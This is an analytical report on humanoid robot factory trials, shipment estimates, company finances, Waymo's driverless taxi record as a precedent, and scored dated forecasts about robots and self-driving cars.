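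These changes are reasonable for a first trial, but they make the trial weak evidence that a humanoid can replace a person in an unmodified factory. Because of the barriers, the trial didn't test whether a walking robot can work safely close to people. Factories may still need a good network even after the barriers are removed. UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands, so a plant that used it would depend on its network connection.

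ZhaoFeng's robots needed more preparation than its factory did. At first they couldn't grip the parts steadily, so the engineers ran roughly 15,000 training grasps while adjusting the grip force and the model. City News Service reports that success rates above 95% are feasible in a laboratory, but that oil stains, passing workers and changing light made the task harder in the factory. The engineers had to keep adding data from the line to raise the success rate above 98%.

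AgiBot says it integrated the robots into the line at Longcheer within 36 hours. That can cover only the final installation, because the whole project took four months. Engineers fixed about 60 problems between December and the end of the June test, including misread sensors that made robots collide.

### A fixed arm for the same job

Fixed arms, the obvious alternative, are much faster. City News Service reports that their cycle time can be as short as 10 seconds, so one arm could load nearly as many parts as four Kuavos. AgiBot concedes that traditional automation remains highly effective for fixed, fast and standardised work, which describes most of what the humanoids did in these trials.

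The argument for humanoids is that many small factories change products too often for a conventional arm. Suppose adapting an arm to a new part takes a 40-hour week, while a humanoid can switch immediately. The humanoid is ahead when the arm starts, but the arm overtakes it about 15 hours later, when each has made about 5,200 parts. The humanoid is therefore better only for runs shorter than that, and its advantage shrinks if it also needs retraining.

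A humanoid can also move around. Figure 02 took about 1.2 million steps to make some 30,000 loads, or 40 steps (nearly 11 metres) per load. An arm bolted to the floor can't cover that distance, so BMW would have had to mount it on a rail or bring the racks closer. But wheels would be enough on a flat factory floor. The robot in BMW's first European pilot with humanoids, Hexagon's AEON, has a human-like body on wheels, and BMW plans to use it in battery assembly and component production in Leipzig.

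The strongest competitor to humanoids may be an ordinary robot arm with a learned policy. Sanctuary AI's wire-plugging arms work on a 2.54-second cycle, far faster than any of the humanoids here. If better policies make robots easier to retrain, arms will benefit too, and humanoids will keep an advantage only where the work requires walking or two arms with a human's reach.

### Moving to a second job

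These deployments are good evidence that humanoids can repeat a simple handling task thousands of times in a prepared place. The robots also coped with some variety. ZhaoFeng's robots handle more than ten types of part, with inner diameters from 80 to 120 millimetres, and AgiBot's took part in several steps of the inspection process. But engineers had adapted the robots to each station, and Li says every new application still requires engineers to retrain the model.

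Google DeepMind's results suggest how much this preparation matters. In general pick-up tasks in July, an Apollo running the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded in 68.4% of attempts from a table, 76.3% from a shelf and 45.7% from the floor, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The 96% in November came from a newer model with several weeks of extra training for one job. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and a broad range of tasks.

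City News Service doesn't expect humanoids to do more technical work in car factories, such as wiring, welding and painting, until about 2034 at the earliest. That looks too pessimistic for the simpler parts of wiring, given what Sanctuary's arms can do, but nothing in the four deployments contradicts it for humanoids.

The trials also do not establish whether the robots are profitable to use. Neither Figure nor AgiBot reports a cost per part in its account, and a full calculation would have to include the cost of the engineers who spent months on site.

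BMW has begun a better test of flexibility. In June 2026 it announced that Figure 03 would start sorting parts for the assembly line at Spartanburg, taking them from large containers and placing them in a trolley in the order workers need them. Figure 02 needed about four months at the plant before it worked daily shifts, and AgiBot's robots took about as long to join Longcheer's main line. If Figure 03 can learn its new job in a few weeks and then switch to another just as quickly, the case for a humanoid over a fixed arm will be much stronger.

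## Humanoid shipments and sales

The trials at BMW, ZhaoFeng and Longcheer used 25 humanoids in total. Manufacturers sold thousands of humanoids in 2025 and probably around 20,000 or more in the first half of 2026. Most of those robots don't do the kind of work the trials tested, and estimates of their number differ widely.

### Five counts for 2025

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, gives the lowest estimate for 2025, reported in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The market research firm Interact Analysis gives the highest, in *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026). Other counts come from the Chinese research institute CAICT (in VietNamNet's *Từ Doraemon đến bàn tay khéo léo đánh piano*), the news agency Xinhua (in Global Times) and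 the research firm Counterpoint (in Robotics and Automation News).

| Counted by | What the count covers | Humanoids in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | Sold worldwide for industrial and professional service use | about 7,000 |
| CAICT | Produced in China | 12,000 |
| Xinhua | Shipped by producers in China | 14,400 |
| Counterpoint | Installed worldwide | 16,000, of which about 13,000 or more in China |
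| Interact Analysis | Produced worldwide | over 20,000 |

Differing definitions explain part of the gap. The IFR leaves out consumer and military robots. It also requires a humanoid to look like a person and to operate autonomously in places designed for people, which presumably excludes remote-controlled dancing robots. Legs are optional, so a human-like upper body on wheels counts.

Interact Analysis counts production, which includes robots that nobody has bought yet. Its 2025 count also includes robots built in December but delivered in January, which would count as 2026 shipments. Production grew tenfold in 2025, so factories were probably building far more robots at the end of the year than at the start.

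The records are also poor. All About Industries, which cites figures from the research firm Omdia, warns that some counts may include orders for delivery in later years, while others leave out some deliveries. Omdia puts Unitree's 2025 deliveries at 4,200, but Interact Analysis puts them above 5,000.

CAICT's figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Interact Analysis estimates that AgiBot and Unitree alone produced over 11,000 humanoids, which would leave fewer than 1,000 for all other Chinese manufacturers combined, but Omdia reports that UBTECH delivered about 1,000. CAICT must have used a narrower definition or missed some producers.

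### AgiBot's share and the world total

Three research firms published counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026. *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (WAM, 2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's count, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (The Standard) gives Counterpoint's, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) summarizes IDC's.

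| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| World shipments | 19,100 | over 22,000 | nearly 25,000 |
| AgiBot | 8,400 | 9,700 | over 8,600 |
| Unitree | 5,900 | over 7,000 | about 5,000 |
| All other makers | 4,800 | about 5,800 | about 11,000 |
| Growth since first half of 2025 | 3.7-fold | nearly 4-fold | 5.3-fold |

Counterpoint credits AgiBot with 9,700 robots and a 43.1% share, figures that AgiBot advertises. They imply a world total of about 22,500 robots, and the share is accurate only if Counterpoint has that total right.

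Chinese industry bodies count many more robots. The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 puts Chinese shipments in the first half of the year at over 40,000, or 97% of the world total, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). Those figures imply a world total of over 41,000, which would lower AgiBot's share to about 24%. Another Chinese group, the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, counts over 30,000 from Chinese vendors, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

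If the committee accepted Counterpoint's numbers for AgiBot and Unitree, all other makers would have shipped about 24,500 humanoids, four times as many as Counterpoint found. China has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, so they could reach this total with an average of fewer than 200 robots each. Foreign researchers could easily overlook small companies. The committee may also count small educational robots or unfilled orders, but Tao and Zhang give no definition. A range of 19,000 to 25,000 has better support, although the three research firms probably rely on some of the same company statements.

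China's share of humanoid shipments depends on whether it means robots sold by Chinese companies or robots bought in China. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) describes IDC's 77.9% as the share that China shipped. Koetsier reports that Chinese vendors shipped 95% and that customers in China bought about 78%. His account is consistent with Interact Analysis's data for 2025, in which Chinese companies made over 90% of humanoids and customers in China received about 75%. Xinhua may also have confused the two measures, because it equates its figure of 14,400 with about eight in ten humanoids shipped worldwide.

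### Who buys humanoids

According to IDC, 69% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Shipments for more practical uses, which make up the remaining 31%, grew roughly tenfold over the same period, from about 760 robots to about 7,700. But these uses include retail and tourism as well as factories and logistics, so the growth isn't a measure of industrial use alone.

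Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70% of shipments as industrial and commercial, which seems to contradict IDC. The difference may depend on what counts as "commercial". ChinaTechNews' *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026) describes Ai Lin, a livestreamer in Hangzhou who paid $30,000 for a humanoid and rents it out for about $443 a day to attract crowds at exhibitions or help with marriage proposals. At that rate, he could recover the price in 68 days of rentals, before other costs. This is a commercial use, yet Ai calls today's humanoids "basically oversized toys" because they can't operate on their own.

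HSBC's Helen Fang estimates that factories account for about 50% of Chinese demand, public and private programmes for 30%, and trade shows and other displays for the remaining 20%. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that she based her estimates on visits to suppliers. Some factory robots may be there to collect training data or take part in trials, so her 50% is an upper limit on the share doing production work.

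Alex Zhou, the founder of LinkerBot, gives a much lower estimate of how many humanoids do useful work. According to iDNES.cz's *Roboti už běhají, zvládnou i kung-fu. O budoucnosti ale rozhodnou jejich ruce*, he thinks companies installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but only a few thousand did real work, while most of the others provided entertainment or demonstrations. Zhou sells robot hands and argues that humanoids need better hands to do more, so he has a commercial reason to stress how little they do now.

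Interact Analysis has better data and reaches a similar answer. It divides humanoids by use into real-world applications, academic research, training and data collection, and entertainment. Only about 10% of those produced in 2025, or roughly 2,000, went to real-world applications, up from dozens in 2024. Most of the real-world projects were small trials that depended on government subsidies, strategic investments or supply-chain partnerships, so operators often would not have bought the robots on commercial grounds alone.

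Robots that collect data do no useful work now, but they could still affect progress over the next five years. If a lack of robot data limits manipulation policies, thousands of robots in training centres could help remove that limit. How much they help will depend on how varied their data is.

### Agility Robotics' revenue and its $300 million order

Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, listed on the Nasdaq on 5 November 2026. Its filing shows revenue of $174,362 for the first half of the year and no robot sales, according to Nexithon Technologies. The company plans to charge about $8,500 a month for its next model (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). At that price, the half-year's revenue would pay for three to four robots for six months.

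Agility had revenue of about $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. According to Dynamo, an investment firm that read the accounts, $1.13 million of the revenue came from related parties, meaning people or companies with a financial connection to Agility. One investor paid $1.04 million of this for five robots. Customers who weren't related parties paid about $650,000 in total.

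The company also reports more than $300 million in committed orders. Nexithon Technologies reports that this is a three-year contract to rent 1,000 robots to a single customer, which is a related party. The rent is about $100,000 per robot per year, close to the planned list price. The customer also receives warrants, or rights to buy shares, that take effect as it deploys the robots. If the warrants are valuable, the customer is in effect paying less than the list price.

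The order also depends on milestones and product specifications. Agility had built only about ten of its new Digit 5 robots and expects to make the model generally available at the end of 2027. The contract is evidence that one investor expects Digit 5 to be useful, but it doesn't show that the current model is.

The warehouse operator GXO provides better evidence, because it has used Digit in Georgia since June 2024 and knows a good deal about the robot's faults. Agility Robotics (2026) announced in October that GXO would deploy Digit at two more sites from early 2027. But GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and does not expect one for a couple of years.

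### Unitree's profit

Unitree, which listed in Shanghai in August, had revenue of 1.817 billion yuan (about $270 million) and a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times. Subtracting the third quarter leaves first-half revenue of 1.152 billion yuan, almost a thousand times Agility's revenue for the same period.

Unitree's revenue grew by 56%, much more slowly than the industry's humanoid shipments. IDC estimates that the average price of a humanoid fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. Unitree also sells four-legged robots, so its humanoid sales could have grown much faster than its total revenue.

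The published totals don't show what share came from research and consumer buyers. Interact Analysis attributes the leading manufacturers' position to demand from researchers, attempts to attract media attention and trials by curious customers. It also reports that sales of Chinese humanoids abroad depend mainly on academic research and entertainment.

These customers can make a manufacturer profitable without the robots replacing any labour. A university may want a robot because its students can try to improve the software, and a performer needs one that can repeat a routine. Unitree's profit is good evidence that a company can build legged robots at a price many people will pay, but weak evidence that those robots can do a warehouse job.

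### Humanoids beside industrial robots

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the number in use to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). The IFR counted 7,000 humanoids, equivalent to about 1% of those installations, and Interact Analysis counted 20,000, or about 3%. Industrial robot installations rose by almost 60,000 from 2024, about three times the highest count of humanoids.

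Humanoids are catching up, however: at the rate Counterpoint gives for the first half of 2026, manufacturers would ship about 45,000 in a year, more than 7% of the figure for industrial robots. But most industrial robots follow scripts and are installed for a specific job. The comparison shows how much more common humanoids must become to matter to factories as a whole, but not whether learned policies are improving.

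### What would measure useful work

Shipments depend on how many robots manufacturers can build, how many customers want them, for whatever reason, and public policy. Interact Analysis considers Chinese government support the main reason for the rapid expansion in 2025. Factory capacity is weaker evidence than shipments. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported in 2025 that Agility's Oregon plant could build over 10,000 robots a year, far more than the company has sold.

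Paid hours would be a better measure. Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across nine sites. Da Costa's *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* puts its 2024 revenue at $310,000. Adding later revenue, excluding robot sales in 2025, brings the total to about $710,000, or $11 per operating hour. At the planned rental price, even a robot that ran nonstop would cost about $12 an hour, so many of the 65,000 hours were probably free, discounted or worked by robots that customers had bought.

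Operating hours also need to be read alongside output. Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) at GXO's Georgia warehouse. If that total is up to date, the site has averaged about 165 totes per working day since June 2024. A person moving one tote a minute could do that in under three hours. Agility's slides list three robots at GXO, but neither company has published how many hours the robots worked or how many totes each moved per hour.

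Repeat orders show that a customer still wants the robots after using them. They are most informative when the buyer has no stake in the manufacturer, pays the full price and orders robots for production rather than another trial. GXO expanded after using the robots, but a company that doesn't yet earn a return on them is still buying partly for the chance to benefit from better ones later.

Interventions per hour show how much human work remains, provided that the operator also reports how long each one takes. Suppose a robot works at a fraction s of a person's speed and needs m minutes of human help per hour. In an hour it saves

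s − m/60

hours of human labour, before counting any supervision. A robot as fast as ZhaoFeng's Kuavos (about 0.4) that needed as much help as the laundry robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners (about five minutes) would save 0.32 hours. If the help took 24 minutes, it would save nothing.

The roughly 2,000 humanoids that went into real-world use in 2025 would do the work of about 630 people if each worked full shifts at 0.32 times a person's output. Interact Analysis found that most of the projects had not gone beyond short demonstrations and small controlled operations, so the robots probably saved much less labour than that.

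## Self-driving cars as a precedent

Humanoids have saved little labour so far, but driverless taxis already do the work of paid drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week with nobody at the wheel. It took about twenty years to get from the first demonstrations to this point.

### From a desert race to fifteen cities

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
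| 2004 | No vehicle finishes a driverless desert race set by DARPA, a US military research agency |
| 2005 | Five vehicles finish a similar race |
| 2007 | Several vehicles complete DARPA's mock city course, with traffic |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo |
| 2015 | A blind man rides alone in a Google car on public roads in Austin |
| 2020 | Waymo opens a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix |
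| 2022 to 2024 | Waymo expands to San Francisco, Los Angeles and, on a small scale, Austin |
| May 2024 | 50,000 paid rides a week |
| March 2026 | 500,000 paid rides a week in 10 cities |
| September 2026 | Over 4,000 cars in 15 cities |

The dates for Waymo's start and its first four cities come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The ride counts come from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* and Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, and the fleet size comes from Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

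Many executives expected this much sooner. Brooks keeps a list from 2017 of 20 dated predictions by industry leaders. The deadlines for 18 have passed, some about seven years ago, and by his count none of those predictions has come true. He judges strictly and doesn't count a service as driverless if remote staff help the cars. But even by a more lenient standard, it took five years to get from a car that could safely carry one passenger in 2015 to a public service in one city.

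Cruise, an early leader owned by General Motors, also failed. It ran the first regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a person who had just been hit by another vehicle. Brooks says the company was not entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024.

Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. Growth then seems to have slowed. In December the company's latest published figure was still "more than 500,000", although it had added five cities. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous peak in April.

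The business is also still small and unprofitable. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, while Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and other ventures, had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Waymo can afford its losses because it raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Few robot makers could lose money on that scale for so long.

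### Safety on city streets

Waymo has much better evidence of reliability than any maker of household or factory humanoids. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that caused death or serious injury were 95% less frequent, or about three where human drivers would have had 58.

The figures for human drivers come from police records for the same cities, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

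The IIHS, which American car insurers fund, reached a similar result on a smaller sample. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

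Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average used to judge Waymo includes old cars and distracted drivers, and say the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. This is a fair objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. It matters less to a city deciding whether to allow the service, because the cars would replace average drivers.

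Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have had serious trouble. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company began freeway service in California in November 2025 and stopped it in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites. Waymo recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway service in July. In November, California banned Waymo from freeways after three cars entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere.

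Floods caused a similar setback in San Antonio. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that water washed a Waymo off a road, and that the company took until October to fix the problem. A car with millions of safe miles on ordinary streets can still fail on a new type of road or in new weather. Robots that move from one factory or home to another will probably have the same difficulty.

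### The people who help driverless cars

When Waymo's software can't decide what to do, it sends a request to a remote worker. The worker looks at the camera images and answers a question or marks where the car should go, but the software still does the driving. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. These figures may leave out requests that staff answer before a car has to stop.

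That is about 73 stops an hour across the state. If each took two minutes of a worker's time, two or three people would be busy on average. But requests can come all at once. At two minutes per request, ten workers can clear 300 an hour. If a blackout causes 600 requests an hour, 600 cars will be waiting after two hours, and the next car to request help will wait two hours.

Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm this. Brooks quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer blocked intersections.

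GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by Fast Company, reports that robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times. People had to move about 60 of them by hand. One robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and emergency dispatchers spent almost three hours on the phone to Waymo.

Waymo responded by telling its cars when there is a power cut so that they ask for confirmation less often. Brooks objects that Waymo is removing a safety check because it lacks the staff to carry it out. He may be right, since a person approved an unknown number of the 7,000 crossings.

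Some help also has to be physical. Brooks reports that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Companies that sell remote help for home robots will have both problems. An internet failure or a faulty update could leave thousands of robots stuck at once, and no remote worker can pick up a robot that has fallen over.

### Tesla's rate of improvement

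Waymo's history doesn't give a rate of technical progress that forecasters can apply to robots. The best-known attempt to calculate such a rate for driving is *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The paper estimates how quickly time horizons are growing in several fields, and its estimate for driving is based on Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise.

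A disengagement occurs when the driver has to take over from the software. METR counts an hour of driving without one as success at an hour-long task. The data comes from a website that combines surveys of Tesla owners with records from two tracking apps. METR took the average distance between disengagements for each software version, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways.

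If failures occur at a constant rate, with an average of M minutes between them, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/M). This chance falls to 50% when t = M × ln 2, or about 0.69M. A car that averages one disengagement every 100 minutes therefore has a 50% time horizon of about 69 minutes.

Tesla's time horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. In software and reasoning, horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for AI systems that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning but were growing at a similar rate, so a field can be far behind and still improve quickly.

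The Tesla figure has several weaknesses. Owners choose when to use the system, and if they use it on more difficult roads as it improves, the data will understate its progress. Drivers may also disengage it because they are nervous, not because the car made a mistake. METR considers the choice of company a bigger problem, because Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the data needed for the same calculation. Driving was also the only field in which METR used real-world results instead of benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which makes them easier to train for, so part of the gap between driving and the other fields may reflect the difference between benchmarks and real-world use.

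Steady improvement can also have sudden effects. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was not on the way to a real taxi service. Texas Public Radio reports that Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November, when it launched driverless rides in San Antonio. Registrations don't show how many cars carry passengers or how often they need help. But once a system is reliable enough to work without a person in the car, a company can expand as fast as it can supply cars and get permission.

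### Eight times or 380 times in five years

At 0.6 doublings a year, the time horizon would double three times in five years, growing by a factor of 8. At the rate of METR's longer trend for software tasks, one doubling every seven months, it would double about 8.6 times, growing by a factor of about 380. If failures occur at a constant rate, the average time between them grows by the same factor as the time horizon.

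The table applies both factors to the Kuavo humanoids that load parts at ZhaoFeng's bearing factory and to Figure's Helix 2.5 tidying toys in unfamiliar homes. The calculation for Helix 2.5 assumes that success with each of 14 toys is independent of the others.

| | 2026 | 8 times better | 380 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuavo: running time between failures | 50 minutes | 6.7 hours | 317 hours |
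| Kuavo: success rate per part | 98% | 99.75% | 99.995% |
| Helix 2.5: success rate for tidying a room | 40% | 89% | 99.8% |

With an eightfold improvement, a Kuavo would need help about once a shift, which would suit many factories but not those that require 99.99% reliability. A 380-fold improvement would reduce that to about once in 40 shifts. Dependable home service requires a roughly 80-fold cut in failures per toy, which would take until about 2037 at Tesla's rate and until 2030 at the software rate.

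The result therefore depends most on the choice of trend. METR also found signs that software horizons had begun doubling every four months in 2024. At that rate, they would grow about 33,000-fold in five years.

No one has shown that either rate holds for robots. One comes from a single company's driver-assistance system and the other from tasks on a computer. To test whether either does, researchers would need several years of failure rates for robots doing the same work under the same conditions.

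The robot data so far covers short periods and is inconsistent. Xiaomi's humanoid cut its failure rate at fitting nuts to about a fifth in four months, which is faster than either trend. But that was one job, and engineers usually fix the easiest faults first. In the Beijing half-marathons, the distance a typical robot could run before breaking down rose by about half in a year. That is almost exactly 0.6 doublings, but the estimate is too uncertain for the match to mean much.

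### Cheap errors and closed sites

Robots could spread faster than driverless cars because many of their mistakes do little harm. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have one injury crash per 265,000 miles, or nearly 9,000 hours of driving at 30 mph, and most cities won't accept a driverless car until it is at least that safe. A robot that folds a towel badly wastes a minute, and ZhaoFeng uses robots that fail about once an hour.

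Learning is also easier when mistakes do little harm. A robot arm can misplace a graphics card hundreds of times while its policy improves, but a car can't safely learn to avoid pedestrians by trial and error. This advantage disappears when a robot handles glass or hot oil, or when a heavy humanoid walks near a child.

Robots can also start in closed sites. A factory owner can put up barriers, keep the lighting constant and decide which parts arrive, whereas Waymo has to cope with whatever is on the road. Waymo also needs public permission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the state's freeway ban will last until there is enough evidence that the cars can drive there safely. A factory has to follow workplace safety rules, but it doesn't need a city's consent to try a robot on a new task.

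Waymo also began in limited areas and expanded gradually, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Closed sites are a good place to start, but they don't prepare robots for homes, which aren't closed environments.

### More varied tasks, contact and data

Driving is a single job, and much of what a car learns in Phoenix is useful in Los Angeles. But a robot that has learned to load bearings has learned little about folding shirts. Waymo could spend 17 years and many billions of dollars on one skill because the market for taxi rides is large. Few factory jobs or household chores would justify that investment, so robot makers need policies that transfer between tasks.

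Brooks adds that a car has only three controls (steering, power and brakes), while a humanoid with five-fingered hands has around 80 joints. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since much of the difficulty in driving is predicting what other people will do, and walking policies already coordinate dozens of joints well. Contact is a stronger reason to expect slower progress, because a robot hand has to touch things with the right force, whereas a car mostly has to avoid touching them.

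Robots have also had less data. At an average of 30 mph, Waymo's driverless miles amount to about 9 million hours, 18 times the half million hours used to train Generalist AI's GEN-1. The gap in volume is closing quickly, because Figure's Index dataset now adds about 9 million hours every six months. But even when a person is driving, a car records data with the same sensors and controls that its self-driving software will use, which isn't true of videos of human hands.

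The analogy works better for individual tasks than for robotics as a whole. Warehouse picking is already past the point Waymo reached in 2020, when it opened to the public. Waymo took another six years to become common in a few cities. At that pace, a robot that enters regular service in 2026 or 2027 would not be as common until 2032 or 2033. Assembling unfamiliar furniture is closer to the stage self-driving cars had reached at the time of the desert races, and at their pace it would still be years from commercial use.

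## Dated robot forecasts and their results

Some forecasts about robots have dates that people can check, as did executives' promises of driverless cars by a certain year. A few of the robot deadlines have passed or fall at the end of 2026.

Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and scores it every year. He added one about dexterity in March 2025, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. The table also includes statements by executives and banks, and a forecast from Rintamaki's *The One Nine Thesis*. It also has answers from AI researchers polled by the group AI Impacts and from LEAP, an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. A dash means the date of the forecast is unclear.

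| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts survey | Robots fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Even odds by about 2022 | Missed |
| 2016 | AI Impacts survey | A two-legged robot beats the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets | Even odds by about 2028 | Probably achieved early |
| Jan 2018 | Brooks | "Dexterous robot hands generally available" | Not before 2030; by 2040 "(I hope!)" | Open |
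| Jan 2018 | Brooks | "A robot that can navigate around just about any US home" | Lab demo not before 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | First date correct, others open |
| Jan 2018 | Brooks | A robot that gives the elderly physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Almost certainly correct |
| Mar 2025 | Brooks | "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands" | Beyond 2036 | Open |
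| 2025 | LEAP experts | Autonomous vehicles provide 20% of US rideshare trips | End of 2030 | Open |
| — | Head of a humanoid company | Humanoids in 10% of US households | 2030 | Open, far behind |
| — | Elon Musk | About one million Optimus robots a year | 2030 | Open |
| Jan 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Humanoids reach human level "this year" | End of 2026 | Wrong |
| 2026 | Rintamaki | Manipulation at "human speed" with 90% "general-purpose reliability" | End of 2026 | Wrong on most readings |
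| Mar 2026 | Bank of America | 90,000 humanoids shipped in 2026, 1.2 million in 2030 | 2026 and 2030 | First probably too high |
| Sept 2026 | Elon Musk | At least a billion humanoids | Within 10 years | Open |
| Oct 2026 | Elon Musk | Optimus deliveries to outside customers | Around the end of 2027 | Open |
| Nov 2026 | JPMorgan | 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids made in the US | 2030 | Open |

### Brooks's earliest dates

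Most of Brooks's entries give the earliest year in which something could happen. Slow progress can't prove such a forecast wrong, so it is safer than one with a latest date. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), Brooks declared two of these forecasts correct about 18 months early, one about the elder-care robot and the other about a robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door. He is very likely right about both, but a 2018 forecast of "not before 2028" for every hard robot task would have done about as well.

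Brooks also says he was too optimistic. He had hoped to see a lab demonstration of package delivery by now, and he thinks his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger". Slow progress can't make a "not before" date wrong, so he evidently treats those years as estimates too. The home robot in his forecast has to cope with clutter, narrow gaps and steps. In September, Figure's robot walked around the furniture in 30 unfamiliar homes, which meets part of that requirement, but none of its three chores involved stairs.

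The predictions about hands are harder to score. Companies already sell robot hands with five fingers, so someone could argue that dexterous hands are "generally available" today. "Pathetic" has no threshold, and Brooks allows that deployed dexterity may improve markedly and still deserve the word. In criticizing current robots, he points out that people can grasp things they can't see and handle several small objects in one hand. A forecaster could build a better test from this by asking when a robot on sale will find a set of keys in a full bag by touch, nine times out of ten, in no more than twice the time a person takes.

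### Surveys and forecasting panels

The AI researchers who answered the 2016 survey were too optimistic about laundry folding and too pessimistic about running. Robots can now fold some garments very reliably, but the published trials don't show one folding a normal mix of clothes at a shop employee's pace, so the laundry forecast was at least four years too early. Honor's robot ran the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026 at a pace that would cover 5 kilometres in about 12 minutes, faster than any person has run that distance. It apparently needed help after a fall, so a strict judge might wait for a race without assistance before counting the running milestone as reached.

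AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated nearly all the questions from 2016 and 2022. Its 2,778 respondents gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Their answers also depended heavily on wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but put the same chance of full automation of all occupations at 2116. This 69-year gap is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks.

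The LEAP panel's early questions covered driverless cars, with robotics due in a later round. Its experts expected autonomous vehicles' share of American rideshare trips to grow from 0.27% in late 2024 to 20% by the end of 2030, slightly more than doubling every year. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, expected 8%, and the public expected 12%.

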